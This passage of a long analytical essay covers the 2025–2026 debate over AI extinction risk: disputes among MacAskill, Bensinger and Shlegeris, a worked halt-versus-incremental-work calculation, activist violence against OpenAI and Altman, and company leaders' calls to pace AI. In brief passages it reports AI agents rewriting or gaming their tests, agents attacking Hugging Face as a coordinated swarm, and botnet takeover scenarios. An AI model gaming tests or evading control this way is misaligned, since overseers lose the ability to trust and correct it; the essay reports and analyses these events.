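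This weakens Collier's suggestion that developers could already control AI behaviour reasonably well. It also supports the commenter who told her that Sable's escape did not require a radical break from earlier systems, since the agents did on a larger scale what coding models had done when they rewrote their tests. Piper's less frightened readers, who imagined a much better ChatGPT, also have less reason to feel reassured. But it fits Collier's claim that when AIs acted against people's interests, their motives had not been very alien, since wanting to know how a test is scored is quite easy to understand.

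Shlegeris's objection looks stronger. He had predicted that researchers would see AIs cause noticeable harm before anyone built a superintelligence, and they have. He also rejects the claim that such experience will not change the outcome. That question remains open because the answer depends on how people respond to the warnings. The early signs were mixed. Yudkowsky and colleagues complain that OpenAI said little until the end of July and that its first announcements greatly understated how serious the incident was.

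Kraus was right that people in a world with such capable AI would be less oblivious than those in Sable's story. Investigators identified AI agents as the culprits, and outside organisations were already testing the leading models when people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In *Maschine gegen Mensch*, the German reviewer Vera Linß (2026) was nonetheless disturbed by how much of Sable's story she recognised from the news.

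That month Shlegeris gave "maybe 20%" odds that misaligned AI would make normal life impossible within a year, whether by killing or enslaving people or through collateral damage such as a major war. Wennerberg (2026) quotes this estimate in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

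## How far the two sides really disagree

William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, posted his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Twitter in September 2025. Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, replied at length, and Shlegeris told Bensinger that he had misunderstood MacAskill. MacAskill then explained his view. The three corrected one another as the exchange went on, and by the end much of the apparent disagreement had gone.

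### MacAskill's review

Zvi Mowshowitz noted that MacAskill praised Yudkowsky and Soares for plainly stating what they believe. MacAskill also called the risk of misaligned AI takeover "enormously important". But he had hoped for the strongest version of their arguments and was disappointed to find them worse than he expected.

He thought their comparison with evolution made alignment look harder than it is. AI developers will be trying to make models that keep pursuing the intended goals in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas evolution involved no comparable effort to make creatures keep maximising their offspring. Developers can watch a model in many deliberately difficult situations, adjust it throughout training, look inside it with tools that partly work, and train it away from wanting power.

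MacAskill also distinguished imperfect alignment from catastrophic misalignment. For example, a superintelligence might ultimately want only paperclips, but prefer a guaranteed amount of resources to an even chance of twice as much or nothing. It might then choose a steady salary from humans over a gamble on taking over the world. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had skipped the crucial period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence, when people could use each generation of AI to help align the next.

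Most of the disagreement was over the policy passage. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that it must become illegal everywhere for AI companies to "charge ahead" as they have been. MacAskill answered that this was extremely unlikely to happen and distracted from practical technical and governance work. A badly designed ban might also stop the leading companies while others caught up, leaving more companies racing if development resumed.

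### The misreading and the correction

Bensinger took MacAskill to be "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen". On this reading, MacAskill opposed government monitoring of computing power and was hopefully assuming that weak AIs would help make alignment manageable, that there would be enough time for it, that the careful companies would make no serious mistakes, that the careless ones would behave or be stopped by the others, and that whoever ended up with superintelligence would use it wisely. Bensinger thought it was hard to be more than 90% sure of all this, which left at least a one-in-ten chance of ruin. He wrote that nobody would let their family board a plane with those odds of crashing, and that if it were the only plane out of a war zone, they would at least be loud about how desperate they were.

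MacAskill's wording gave Bensinger some excuse, since a person who objects to a law against charging ahead seems to object to almost any limit on the race. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and disliked the review for other reasons, thought MacAskill had phrased the sentence badly and was rejecting only the book's particular plan for a worldwide ban. Before Bensinger published, Harms warned him that readers might accuse him of treating MacAskill as an extremist, but Harms didn't press the point because he assumed Bensinger knew more about MacAskill's views. Bensinger later explained that he had been thinking of MacAskill's earlier views, when, as he remembered them, MacAskill was mostly unconcerned about near-term catastrophes.

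MacAskill conceded the poor wording but rejected most of the other criticism. He called the current situation "f-ing crazy" and said the option to slow AI development in the future would be extremely valuable. He supported monitoring computing power because he likes society to have more options. He considered the risk of AI takeover "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)" and put his own estimate between 1% and 10%. He wanted an "everything and the kitchen sink" response of many technical and political measures that each help a bit. These include ways to slow an intelligence explosion, the period when AIs take over AI research and speed it up.

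He was much less keen on slowing down now. He said he flip-flops on the question and currently leans towards thinking a little more speed would be mildly good. He argued that if powerful AI arrives sooner, it will have fewer chips to run on, so later progress may be more gradual, and society will start paying attention earlier. He even thought it would have been good if researchers had found human-level algorithms at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field of AI began, because they would have had to wait for the hardware. A reader replied that a slow intelligence explosion would have started before anyone had even considered the alignment problem.

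### What they shared and what they did not

MacAskill and Bensinger turned out to agree on the following, and Shlegeris objected to none of it:

- Misaligned AI could take over, so people misusing AI is not the only serious danger.
- The present situation is crazy, and nobody should assume that the people who build superintelligence will use it well.
- Governments should be involved, and should monitor large concentrations of computing power.
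- The world needs the ability to slow AI development later and may well have to use it.

Shlegeris believed that MacAskill also thought the AI companies reckless and incompetent compared with what one would hope for, given the stakes.

They still disagreed about these points:

- **The odds.** Shlegeris is less optimistic than MacAskill, but both reject the claim that superintelligence built on current trends would almost certainly kill everyone. Bensinger defends it.
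- **What alignment research can achieve in time.** MacAskill expects a lot of help from AIs that are not yet superhuman, and Bensinger expects very little.
- **A halt now.** Bensinger wants one. MacAskill does not, and Shlegeris had already written in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that the book "makes poor recommendations".
- **Distraction.** MacAskill thinks the demand for a halt may draw effort away from better work. Bensinger thinks it mostly doesn't.

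Much of the remaining disagreement depends on the argument about alignment research. Bensinger, paraphrasing a conversation with a colleague at MIRI, expected humans and weak AIs to make "basically none" of the necessary progress while companies race. An AI capable of solving alignment could probably also notice that its aims differ from ours, and so might not want to help. Like Harms, he thought gradual progress would not remove the problem. If a ruler gives a general one new soldier per day, tests of the general's loyalty while he is weak are a poor guide to what he will do once he can stage a coup.

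MacAskill replied that this might show the work to be insufficient, but not that it makes no difference. Researchers will have help from AI, and they may gain time through safeguards or deals with misaligned AIs. He asked how anyone could be so confident that all this would fail to lower the risk. A reader asked in return how anyone could be confident that it would be enough. That is a fair challenge to someone who opposes every limit on AI, but MacAskill wants other measures too, so his argument only requires the research to lower the risk somewhat.

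Harms moved somewhat closer to MacAskill's view. He had believed that any imperfectly aligned AI with a real opportunity to disempower people would cause a catastrophe. The review led him to think that an AI close to accepting human correction might let the opportunity pass, and that people could then improve it gradually and carefully. He still doubted that the companies would be careful enough to build such an AI, and he attributed much of his remaining disagreement with MacAskill to different expectations about how incompetent people are.

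### Why readers could miss the agreement

Bensinger complained that hardly any readers of MacAskill's review would have guessed how much the two of them agreed on. The post had over 100,000 views, and Bensinger expected it to leave people more confused about the danger. He said he would have felt "dramatically more positive" about it if MacAskill had added just one sentence about the value of being able to slow down. Shlegeris had supplied that sentence during the argument, and MacAskill later repeated it word for word.

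Shlegeris answered that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to emphasise near-certain doom instead of the weaker claims, which he agreed were the main ones that matter for decisions. He thought it was reasonable for a reviewer to respond to what they emphasised. He also complained that when optimists say things will probably be fine because of some feature of the world, MIRI staff often mistake this for a plan that is supposed to guarantee safety.

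Bensinger granted that critics may attack the stronger claim, but he still wanted them to emphasise the weaker ones when addressing the public. Shlegeris is right about what a fair review requires, and Bensinger is right that MacAskill could easily have added the extra sentence. But MacAskill had already included roughly such a sentence when he called takeover risk "enormously important". Bensinger barely noticed it and thought it might be a polite way to describe a risk of one in 10,000. A critic who wants readers to know how worried he is would do better to give a number or name a policy he supports.

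### A halt or incremental work: an illustration

Bensinger said that MIRI cared far more about the claims he and MacAskill agreed on than about whether the risk was 20% to 50% or higher. Collier had argued that details matter, because different stories about an AI takeover call for different policies. The simple calculation below uses invented numbers to show when the size of the risk affects the choice between a halt and incremental work.

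Suppose a group of advocates can put the same effort into either incremental measures or a campaign for a halt. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if they do neither. Incremental work removes a fraction *r* of the risk, so it lowers the chance of catastrophe by *p* × *r*. The campaign succeeds with probability *h*, and a halt removes nearly all of the risk, so on average the campaign lowers the chance by about *p* × *h*. Incremental work is the better choice when

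*p* × *r* > *p* × *h*.

Since *p* appears on both sides, it cancels, and the choice depends only on whether *r* is larger than *h*.

| View | *p* | *r* | *h* | Gain from incremental work | Gain from halt campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate odds, useful incremental work | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | **0.06** | 0.01 |
| Near-certain doom, almost useless incremental work | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0095 | **0.0475** |
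| Near-certain doom, useful incremental work | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 | **0.285** | 0.0475 |
| Low odds, almost useless incremental work | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.001 | **0.005** |

Someone who is nearly certain of doom should still choose incremental work if it removes 30% of the risk, and someone who puts the risk at 10% should campaign for a halt if nothing else works. MacAskill mentioned the second position as a logical possibility but said he didn't know anyone who held it. In practice, people who think alignment research is hopeless also tend to expect disaster. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects disaster too, has hope for smaller measures, and he called the choice "a math problem" that depends on whether they work. He thinks people who share that hope should add that they would also support a halt.

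One reader told MacAskill that his "easier wins" were not wins, since they would not bring the risk of takeover below 50%. But if they cut it from 95% to 55%, they would still do about eight times as much good as the halt campaign in the table. The advocates would then have made the right choice, even though the world would remain in terrible danger.

The other number, *h*, is a guess about politics. Bensinger warned that dismissing a proposal as unlikely can be self-fulfilling, because its chances depend partly on how many people are willing to ask for it. He wondered whether MacAskill would seriously consider a global shutdown if it looked ten or twenty times more achievable. With the numbers in the first row, a little more than six times would be enough.

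### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that a halt has no drawbacks. Let *c* be the size of those drawbacks, on a scale where a catastrophe is 1. The campaign's gain is then *h* × (*p* − *c*), and *p* no longer cancels. With *h* at 0.05 and *c* at 0.1, the gain is 0.0425 for someone who puts the risk at 95% and only 0.005 for someone who puts it at 20%. At 5% the result is negative, so a person with odds like MacAskill's could reasonably think that a successful campaign would do more harm than good. One drawback he had in mind was that people afraid of AI might centralise its development, which would make it easier for a small group of humans to seize power.

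The calculation also assumes that advocates must choose. If they have enough people and money for both efforts, and neither affects the other, the two together remove *p* × (*r* + *h* − *r* × *h*) of the risk. In the first row that is 0.067, more than incremental work alone removes. Some work, such as tracking who has the chips, serves both purposes, since any government that wanted a halt would need that information first. Harms endorsed MacAskill's kitchen-sink approach on condition that it included shutting down advanced training runs. Another reader asked MacAskill why he couldn't include "propose to the public a plan that would actually work" among his small measures.

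But the efforts probably do affect each other. MacAskill feared that calls for a halt would lead people to neglect easier wins, or to give up because they thought a decades-long ban would never happen. He had seen the same defeatism about climate change. On the first row's numbers, the campaign does more harm than good if it reduces the effectiveness of incremental work by more than an eighth. Incremental work could also hurt the campaign. Harms worried that the public would see optimistic researchers working hard and conclude that nobody needed to take drastic action. On the second row's numbers, incremental work does net harm if it cuts the campaign's chance of success by more than about a fifth.

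These thresholds are low enough that fairly small side effects could decide the question. Bensinger guessed that pushing for monitoring and regulation does not hinder other safety work much, unless that work involves building superintelligence. MacAskill's main evidence on the other side was one donor who had been put off.

### Facts, strategy and tone

The deepest disagreements are about facts. MacAskill and Bensinger differ over whether lessons from weak AIs will carry over to strong ones, how much the weak ones can help, and how competently companies will behave. Their estimates of the odds of disaster mostly follow from their views on these questions. The chance of getting a halt is also a factual question, but machine-learning researchers have no special authority on it.

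The real strategic conflict is over timing. MacAskill and MIRI could both support a law on monitoring chips, then oppose each other over a law to stop large training runs next year. MIRI wants a halt and MacAskill slightly prefers going faster, and more careful wording would not resolve that disagreement. People who agree about the risk can also disagree about strategy, including whether Yudkowsky and Soares should make the halt their main public demand.

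Much of the anger in September 2025 was about tone. Bensinger wanted MacAskill to sound more alarmed. MacAskill partly sympathised, but he disliked the suggestion on Twitter that people should unite rather than disagree. Bensinger apologised for misreading him. MacAskill said he was "pretty agnostic" about whether Yudkowsky and Soares did more good than harm by shouting their message. In 2026 Bensinger was almost as unsure about effective altruism, MacAskill's movement, writing that its net effect on AI risk was probably positive but that he was highly uncertain.

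## Protest, lawbreaking and violence

MacAskill and Bensinger could narrow their dispute by correcting each other's accounts of the odds and the policies. Groups that fell out over tactics had less to discuss. They wrote rules, expelled people who broke them, and usually said so in public. Most of this distancing was among groups that want a long pause or a ban, so it did not separate moderates from maximalists.

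### Rules on lawbreaking

PauseAI counts damage to property as violence and forbids its volunteers to do anything illegal. They may not chain themselves to doors, barricade gates or trespass at an AI company. Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI also vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging so that nobody associates it with extreme views.

Stop AI's founders thought this approach too polite. They drew on Gene Sharp's 1973 book *The Methods of Nonviolent Action*, which describes sit-ins, obstruction and deliberately seeking imprisonment. Reichstadter had already used such tactics when he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a Washington bridge in 2022 to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. In November 2025 the group's legal defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. In early December Reichstadter went to jail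 for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

Stop AI also treats property damage as violence, according to *You can't trust violence*, an April 2026 post by an advocate who favours that definition. The two groups therefore both rule out sabotage but disagree about obstruction and trespass. The post argues that most people will call arson violent however activists define the word, and that fires can hurt people. Property owners may also lawfully use force against an intruder, so an attack on a building can turn into a fight. A few arsons and tree-spikings were enough to earn the environmental movement the label "ecoterrorist".

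Hunger strikes are lawful and physically harm only the striker, but they are harder to ignore than a short rally. Transformer reported that a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike in 2025 to protest against superintelligence. Reichstadter held his strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Michael Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, had been to a small, brief PauseAI protest and found it frustrating. He thought companies would respond only to someone who came every day and was "actually being annoying". He took Gandhi's fasts as his model, but Gandhi was confronting a government, while the AI strikers addressed companies whose competitors would carry on without them. Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind stopped building models.

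### The OpenAI lockdown

In late October 2025 Stop AI's members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did. On 16 November Kirchner quarrelled with the others over the wording for a demonstration and walked out of the meeting. Hall said Kirchner came to him that evening demanding access to the group's money, and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Hall said Kirchner apologised the next day but added, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me."

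Members called the police, to no effect, and expelled Kirchner. When he missed a court hearing over his February arrest, they went to his flat and found it unlocked and empty. They warned the police again and alerted several AI companies. The advocate who wrote *You can't trust violence* also phoned the companies' security teams.

Before dawn on Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Late that morning someone called the police about a man making threats near OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and OpenAI told its staff to stay inside. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, drawing on reporting by Wired, adds that the man may have tried to acquire weapons.

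Nobody attacked OpenAI, and the evidence that Kirchner planned to is second-hand. Callers told the police that he had threatened to murder people. Stop AI's statement, which Wilkins quotes in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, is more cautious, saying that his erratic behaviour and renunciation of nonviolence made Hall fear that he "might procure a weapon". Kirchner was still missing in mid-April 2026, according to Goldman, so his own account was not available.

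He had co-founded Stop AI, which named him publicly on 22 November. PauseAI condemned violence and specifically disavowed him.

### The attack on Altman's home

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Security staff put out the fire. Less than an hour later, a man attacked the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas.

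The federal complaint, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), alleges that he travelled from Texas to kill the company's chief executive. At the headquarters he allegedly said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Officers allegedly found him with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document whose first part he had titled "Your Last Warning". In it he allegedly advocated killing AI chief executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and asked others to join him.

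Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which under federal law includes firebombs. San Francisco's district attorney added charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, and called the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life", as Bloomberg reported in *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). The defendant pleaded not guilty to those two charges on 5 May, according to the Associated Press (2026).

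*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June police were trying to identify a woman who they thought might have helped the suspect. She had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. On 8 July the court scheduled his preliminary hearing, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported new information about his mental health. No jury had then heard the evidence about what he did or intended.

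Moreno-Gama had much weaker ties to the movement than Kirchner. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. He had no role in the group and attended no events. The Decoder (2026) reported that he wrote on the server on 3 December 2025 that it was "time to actually act", and that a moderator told him the group would ban him if he called for violence. His username was "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against machines in the *Dune* novels.

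He also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. According to Stop AI, someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. KRDO reported that he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of an AI podcast. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive.

Much of this comes from groups with an interest in playing down the connection. But PauseAI also disclosed that it banned Moreno-Gama only after the attack, and that a moderator had begun deleting his messages before others realised that investigators might need them. The Justice Department's announcement mentions no advocacy group.

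People from all parts of the field condemned the attack. On the day it happened, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". Nathan Calvin of Encode, a youth advocacy group, wrote that no disagreement with Altman or OpenAI could justify it. PauseAI condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment, and on 14 April Stop AI said that its current leaders were "deeply committed to nonviolence". Soares of MIRI answered people who said that even talking about extinction was incitement: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

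Early reports described a second attack on Altman's home two days after the first. Police arrested two people for negligently firing a gun, but OpenAI said the incident was unrelated to Altman, as Mowshowitz noted in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*.

### Do warnings of extinction invite violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of the movement, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even if nobody calls for violence. She argued that nobody should be surprised when someone takes extreme action if prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent. She saw the November lockdown as a warning that the movement had ignored. Others wanted people to stop promoting the idea that AI could end humanity. Mowshowitz objected that they offered no argument about whether the idea was true.

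Yudkowsky's reply, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), begins by distinguishing lawful force from private force. He argues that good laws make force predictable, so people know which few authorities may use it and how to avoid it, much as taxpayers know they can stay out of jail by paying their taxes. Private violence gives people no such assurance. Under the treaty he wants, Altman would have to obey the same ban on building superintelligence as everyone else and would have nothing else to fear.

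One reader objected that states often use force capriciously, so violence is not lawful in Yudkowsky's sense just because a government commits it. This is a fair point about bad governments, and Yudkowsky limited his claim to well-functioning ones. The objection does not justify throwing a firebomb at night without warning. His 2023 airstrike passage is a harder case because the threat extended to countries that had signed no agreement.

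He also argued that individual violence would not work. A ban has to apply everywhere, since a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in California. Removing an executive or ruining a company changes little, because other companies would buy the chips and hire the researchers. He compared violence against AI companies to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not work however desperate the parent was.

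Another reader thought this comparison would not persuade the people who most needed to hear it. The attacker probably believed that Altman was speeding up the race and that removing him would gain time, whereas nobody thinks puppies cause cancer. Yudkowsky's own essay leaves some room for that belief, because it says that shutting down 5% of AI research would mean everyone dies "after slightly more time", and a desperate person might want the extra time. So the argument against violence also depends on his claim that violence loses a movement the sympathy of the public and politicians. Other movements offer better evidence on that than one firebombing, but after this one OpenAI carried on and opponents such as Garry Tan gained an argument against the whole field.

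Mowshowitz added that violence would be wrong even if it worked. He thought advocates emphasized that it doesn't work because that was the less obvious point, and he objected when critics took this to mean that advocates didn't consider violence immoral.

None of this settles whether the warnings helped cause what happened, since a true and lawful statement can still push an unstable listener towards violence. Fear of extinction seems to have been part of the motive in both cases. Kirchner often talked about the possibility of AI killing his sister, and friends thought he was suffering under the strain. Moreno-Gama had written "A Eulogy for Man", and The Decoder judged that he had probably acted out of fear of extinction. *You can't trust violence* argues that movements usually turn violent because someone oppresses their members, but concedes that people who bombed abortion clinics are a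 counterexample. They said they were preventing the murder of children, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone might justify violence in a similar way.

Weiss-Blatt is therefore probably right that such beliefs can contribute to violence, but showing that the warnings were decisive is much harder. Kirchner had long held his beliefs while committed to nonviolence, and he abandoned that commitment during a quarrel over messaging and money. Moreno-Gama's remark about Luigi Mangione points to an example of violence unrelated to extinction. Mowshowitz noted that nobody knew how far PauseAI's rhetoric had influenced Moreno-Gama and how far he had sought out the server because of what he already believed. More than 100,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a prohibition, so very few of those who take the danger seriously have done anything like this.

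Blaming everyone who frightens the public would also implicate the companies. Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and after the attack he wrote that "The fear and anxiety about AI is justified", SFist (2026) reported. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders to tone down their own rhetoric. Angelo (2026) listed examples of this rhetoric, including Amodei's warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

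Mowshowitz proposed a narrower rule. Under it, people who believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence should say so, because that is a claim about cause and effect. They should stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, and stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, even if they think these statements are accurate. The rule allows the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book but not Stop AI's accusation that OpenAI is guilty of attempted murder. It restricts advocates little, since they can still state any probability and ask for any law, and it removes language that singles out a particular person as the enemy.

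### Does organised protest prevent violence?

PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made it more important "to give people something other than violence to do". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* similarly argues that people who believe they can restrain AI companies through votes and laws are less likely to turn to violence, and adds that OpenAI has repeatedly fought such laws.

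The two cases only partly support this. Kirchner was exasperated by the movement's slow progress, which fits Platformer's explanation, but he had co-founded a protest group and joined its protests before he gave up on nonviolence. Moreno-Gama spent about two years on PauseAI's server without joining a campaign. A warning from one group and a refusal from another did not stop him. A moderated public forum is evidently a weak safeguard against someone who says little.

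Kirchner's fellow activists knew him well enough to notice the change in him, and they alerted the police and the companies within days. An organised group can at least notice and report such a change in a member, though Stop AI's new leader also thought the group should rely less on fear.

### Lines further out

The people who reported Kirchner wanted AI companies shut down, and some had broken the law to demand it. Stop AI says it removed both of its founders in 2025. PauseAI US had already expelled the two men for wanting to break the law at all. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people too easily confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force.

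Opponents gave the groups little credit for these distinctions. Some said that anyone who really expected extinction would use violence, so advocates who condemned it must be cowards or liars. One asked Elmore why she did not bomb a data centre. Yudkowsky told young supporters to treat such taunts as a reason to avoid violence, because opponents would not goad them into it unless they expected to benefit.

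## AI company leaders and the call to slow down

After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, OpenAI's policy chief asked the industry to tone down its rhetoric. By September, the heads of the largest AI companies were warning the public more loudly than before and agreeing that they should slow down. They count as moderates because they take the danger seriously and want much less than a halt. But they also build the technology and stand to make fortunes from it, and some try not to sound like "doomers".

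### Amodei against doomerism

Amodei published a long essay called *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. According to Semafor, he wrote that world-transforming AI could be two years away, and that it might seize power, help autocrats repress their people or let individuals create bioweapons. He thought disaster was plausible but not inevitable.

Dario Amodei also criticised the pessimists. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported his view that "doomerism" peaked in 2023 and 2024 and was often expressed in exaggerated language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He objected just as much to the talk of opportunity that replaced it, because he thought real danger was considerably closer in 2026 than in 2023. The remedies in his essay included controls on chip exports to China, safety research and transparency rules. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay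 on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought these remedies were the best reason to read the essay.

Amodei distanced himself more from the doomers' tone than from their fears. He puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, which is higher than MacAskill's estimate of the risk of AI takeover. Pessimists may also be right even if they sound like preachers. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz thought Amodei's essay was good in many respects, and it slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic.

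### Warnings from inside the companies

That July, more than a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta went further and signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, since no company or country wants to slow down alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Stan (2026) reported the count on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and more people signed later. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. MIRI had been asking for something similar, which it called an "off-switch", but it wants governments to use it.

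On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that his argument was more specific than that phrase. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

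He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). If he is right, some of the difference between company leaders and doomers was only in presentation.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint about OpenAI and DeepMind in 2023.

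Some engineers thought Hubinger should not have given a number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that when an alignment lead says "10%", the public assumes it is an expert estimate. Yet nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. This lack of evidence is a good reason to treat the figure as a personal judgement. But the same objection applies equally to anyone who is confident the risk is tiny, and governments have to act on some view of the risk.

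Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned, and was about to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck.

### Pacing, pausing and halting

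Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), a scenario much like the science fiction he had complained about in January.

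He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR's, the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
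3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Unlike a pause, his plan would let companies keep training more powerful models, as long as they took longer to make each one safe. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quoted his warning that Chinese projects will overtake American companies if the American companies slow down by more than their lead. Unless China joins in, the length of the slowdown therefore depends on how far behind the Chinese companies are rather than on how dangerous the technology is.

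He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He therefore thought studying them to make later AI safe was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but it leaves out the time governments need. In July his own co-founder and more than a thousand others had complained that the world lacked the tools to slow AI down. Governments could have spent the previous three years building those tools.

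Amodei's rivals agreed with him within hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023, although Berkowitz said he had stayed out of earlier calls to slow down. Altman also agreed and said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work.

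### Agreement about the danger, distrust of the companies

Fight for the Future's *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) appeared two days later. The digital rights group had fought the use of AI in surveillance and war. Its director, Evan Greer, accepted that unregulated AI threatens human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself", but she did not trust "self-interested billionaires" to write the rules. She wanted Congress to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected, and to hold companies accountable for harm they had already done.

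Greer also wanted rules that wouldn't undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies. Such rules would be hard to combine with pacing, and harder with a halt, because once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can make its users wait before they build on it. So a group like hers can share the maximalists' alarm and still oppose much of what they ask for.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. A company in the lead has less to lose than its rivals if everyone slows down together. David Sacks, the former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he would take it as proof that they wanted regulation to protect them from competitors,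 or that the call to slow down was an "election-season psyop".

Anthropic partly accepted the dare. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and announced some voluntary steps. Amodei wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own.

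People who want a stop thought this was far too little. After the September essay, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei needed to stop the car but was only offering to slow to 50. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) revised the offered speed from 50 km/h to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

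Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, tried to measure the slowdown. He works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, and he welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction. The group's model gave these median delays, with wide uncertainty:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
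|---|---|---|
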